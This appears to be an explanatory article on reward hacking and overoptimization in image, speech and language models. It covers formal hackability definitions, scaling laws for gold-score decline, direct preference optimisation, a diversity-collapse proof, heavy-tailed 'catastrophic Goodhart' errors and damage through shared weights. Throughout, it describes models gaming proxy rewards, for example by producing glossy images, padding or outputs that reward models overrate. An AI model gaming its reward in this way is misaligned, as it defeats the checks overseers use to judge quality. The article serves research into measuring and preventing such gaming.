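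An image generator's probabilities can vary continuously, so the pessimistic result applies: any useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks all possible generators exactly as the true reward does. The definition is therefore little help in predicting which training runs will cause damage. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict, because it includes pairs of models that training may never reach. They also acknowledge that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

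The definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), like that of He and colleagues, requires the true reward to fall below the original model's. It also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the original model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the *Correlated Proxies* definition is less strict and uses it to prove that a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable.

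The newer definition does separate some of the cases. If ImageReward were the true reward, Flow-GRPO's text training without the penalty would count as hacking, because ImageReward fell. Training with the penalty would not, because ImageReward rose.

### Where true quality peaks

Neither definition indicates how far training can go before quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

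"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distance from the original model, d, is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

The next table gives the formulas that fitted the change in gold score, where α and β are positive constants that differ between the methods. The other rows follow from these formulas. The change peaks where its derivative is zero, so α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β − β log d = 0 for reinforcement learning.

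| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n reaches its peak of 1 at a distance of 2 and falls to zero at 4. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain from reinforcement learning reaches its peak of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and falls to zero at 7.4.

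Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the original model, where its slope becomes infinite. Larger proxy models had a lower β. In the reinforcement learning example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raise the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data for the proxy also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

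Random errors in the proxy alone wouldn't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still comes with half a point of true score on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its scores are less reliable.

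Some image results show a similar rise and fall. In the DeRaDiff experiments, PickScore rose slightly and then fell as the penalty weakened. But other qualities declined from early in training, as CLIPScore did under Han and Li's safety reward. The covariance identity allows both patterns, since an omitted property's covariance with the reward can be negative from the start or turn negative later.

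In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In Flow-GRPO's text training, the penalty did more, preserving better image quality at the same text reward. This may be because a text reader gives no extra reward for a blurred background, while Gao and colleagues' proxies gave some bad answers higher scores. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

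### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but show the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones.

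The win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original. With weak penalties, most models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less affected.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula is right.

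With a stronger penalty, the length of a summary explained more of how training had changed its probability. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited room to change relies more on simple features. They didn't test image generators, but if the same happens there, a strong penalty could still allow simple changes such as brighter colours while limiting improvements that are harder to learn.

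### A proof that variety must collapse

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that reward hacking, by which they mean a loss of variety, is inevitable without a penalty or similar restriction. The central point of their proof, which uses calculus, is that the average reward cannot exceed the highest reward, and can equal it only if the generator always draws an image that earns the highest reward. If only one image does so for a given prompt, the optimal generator always draws that image.

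Most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. The objective is the average reward alone, so variety has no value. The proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution of images and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that the reward isn't flat at its maximum, which rules out a large set of images tied for the highest reward. With a KL penalty of any strength, the optimal distribution still includes every image the original model could produce, though some may become extremely rare.

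A text reader violates the assumption about a flat maximum because it gives every image with the right letters a reward of 1. An optimal generator could therefore draw a wide variety of signs. Yet diversity fell when He and colleagues trained a generator to draw text without a penalty, which the proof can't explain. The loss may have occurred because GRPO reinforces whichever legible images the generator happens to draw, and because changing the weights affects other images too.

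The proof implies that a better reward for single images wouldn't be enough to preserve variety, whereas Clark and colleagues had written that reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards. The same argument explains why dropout didn't stop the collapse in their experiments. Averaging the reward over all the ways of randomly switching off units gives another fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image.

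The proof doesn't predict a loss of prompt alignment, because a reward that judged alignment perfectly would select an image that matches the prompt. But Jena and colleagues found one when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore or HPSv2. The fine-tuned models consistently had lower CLIP scores than the originals, and their images looked more cartoonish, even when the prompt asked for a photo. This comes from the style the rewards favour, rather than from the mathematics of the optimum.

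To preserve variety, Jena and colleagues mostly use the original model's predictions in the early denoising steps, which determine the layout, and gradually switch to those of the fine-tuned model. In more than 1,500 votes from 36 people, this produced more varied images than the fine-tuned model alone. But it didn't improve prompt alignment much. The method assumes that each of the original model's layouts has a high-reward image close to it, which is more plausible for changing the style than for correcting the number of objects.

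### When a KL penalty costs almost nothing

Whether a KL penalty can protect quality depends partly on how often the reward is wrong by a large amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(s·x) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s.

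In an invented example, a model raises the probability that its proxy reward exceeds t to 1/t. This adds roughly 1 or more to the average reward for any t. The next table gives the KL divergence from the original model when that probability was originally 1/t² (a heavy tail) and when it was exp(−t) (a light tail).

| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
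| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by producing ever rarer and more extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some models reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original. If the extreme outputs score highly only because of errors in the proxy reward, true quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

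More encouragingly, they prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the average quality of the optimal model grow without limit.

The negative theorem proves that bad models exist, but not that training would find them. To see whether current reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open language reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that scored as highly as possible on one of the two. A model that produced the highest-scoring text in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

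A reward with a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case. Text accuracy, object detection scores and Han and Li's safety reward all have fixed ranges, so unlimited errors can't explain the damage in those experiments.

A KL penalty can still fail when the reward is bounded. In Asonitis and colleagues' speech experiments, a penalty of 0.1 didn't stop the model trained on SCOREQ from producing padding. At the optimum for that penalty, a reward higher by 1 multiplies an output's odds by about 22,000. A reward model that consistently overrates one kind of output can therefore overwhelm the penalty even without a heavy tail.

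Such a consistent bias may also violate the encouraging theorem's assumption that error and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems not to hold in practice. GARDO's penalty on suspicious images doesn't depend on it, but the penalty works only if the other scorers catch the error.

### Damage to prompts outside the training set

These results describe how optimisation selects outputs. An output can become more common because the reward model overrates it, as with glossy faces, or a property can decline because the reward doesn't measure it, as with scenery. Like the covariance identity, the theorems generally treat outputs as freely chosen and leave out the effects of shared weights.

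Those effects matter because some of the damage in the image cases appeared on prompts outside the training set. For example, training for counting, without a penalty, worsened images on DrawBench, and safety tuning that contracted the text embeddings damaged images of food.

A simple calculation shows how shared weights can cause this. Let R be the average reward on the training prompts and Q the quality of images for some other prompt. Training takes a small step of size η along the gradient of R, written ∇R, which is the direction that raises the reward fastest. To a first approximation, this changes Q by

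η · (∇R · ∇Q)

where the dot between the gradients means multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. If each prompt had its own weights, the two gradients would have no weights in common, and the product would be zero. With shared weights, it can be positive or negative. It was presumably positive when DDPO learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike by training on other animals and activities.

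Suppose a network has two weights, R is the reward on the training prompts, and Q is the image quality for a prompt outside the training set. Let ∇R = (2, 1) and ∇Q = (−1, 1). A step of size η = 0.1 along ∇R raises the reward by 0.5 and lowers Q by 0.1. Training never generates images for the other prompt, so the loss doesn't depend on how the reward model would score them. A step of the same size η along (1.5, 1.5) would raise the reward by 0.45 and leave Q unchanged. Much of the damage can therefore be avoidable, but finding the better step requires some measure of quality on other prompts.

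Rafailov and colleagues' result on outputs missing from a preference dataset comes closest to this problem. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B the same probability, and people compare them twice, preferring a different one each time. The loss in direct preference optimisation then depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A model that gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.05 each and puts the remaining 0.9 on an answer nobody has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference, it moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

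The loss contains no term for a prompt that never appears in the dataset, so the model's behaviour on that prompt depends on how the network generalises, which the result doesn't determine.

The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO also covers only the training prompts, yet it preserved most of the image quality on DrawBench. Keeping the network's predictions close to the original's for shop signs evidently kept them fairly close for other subjects too. None of these theorems predicts this effect, because it depends on how the network's weights connect different prompts.
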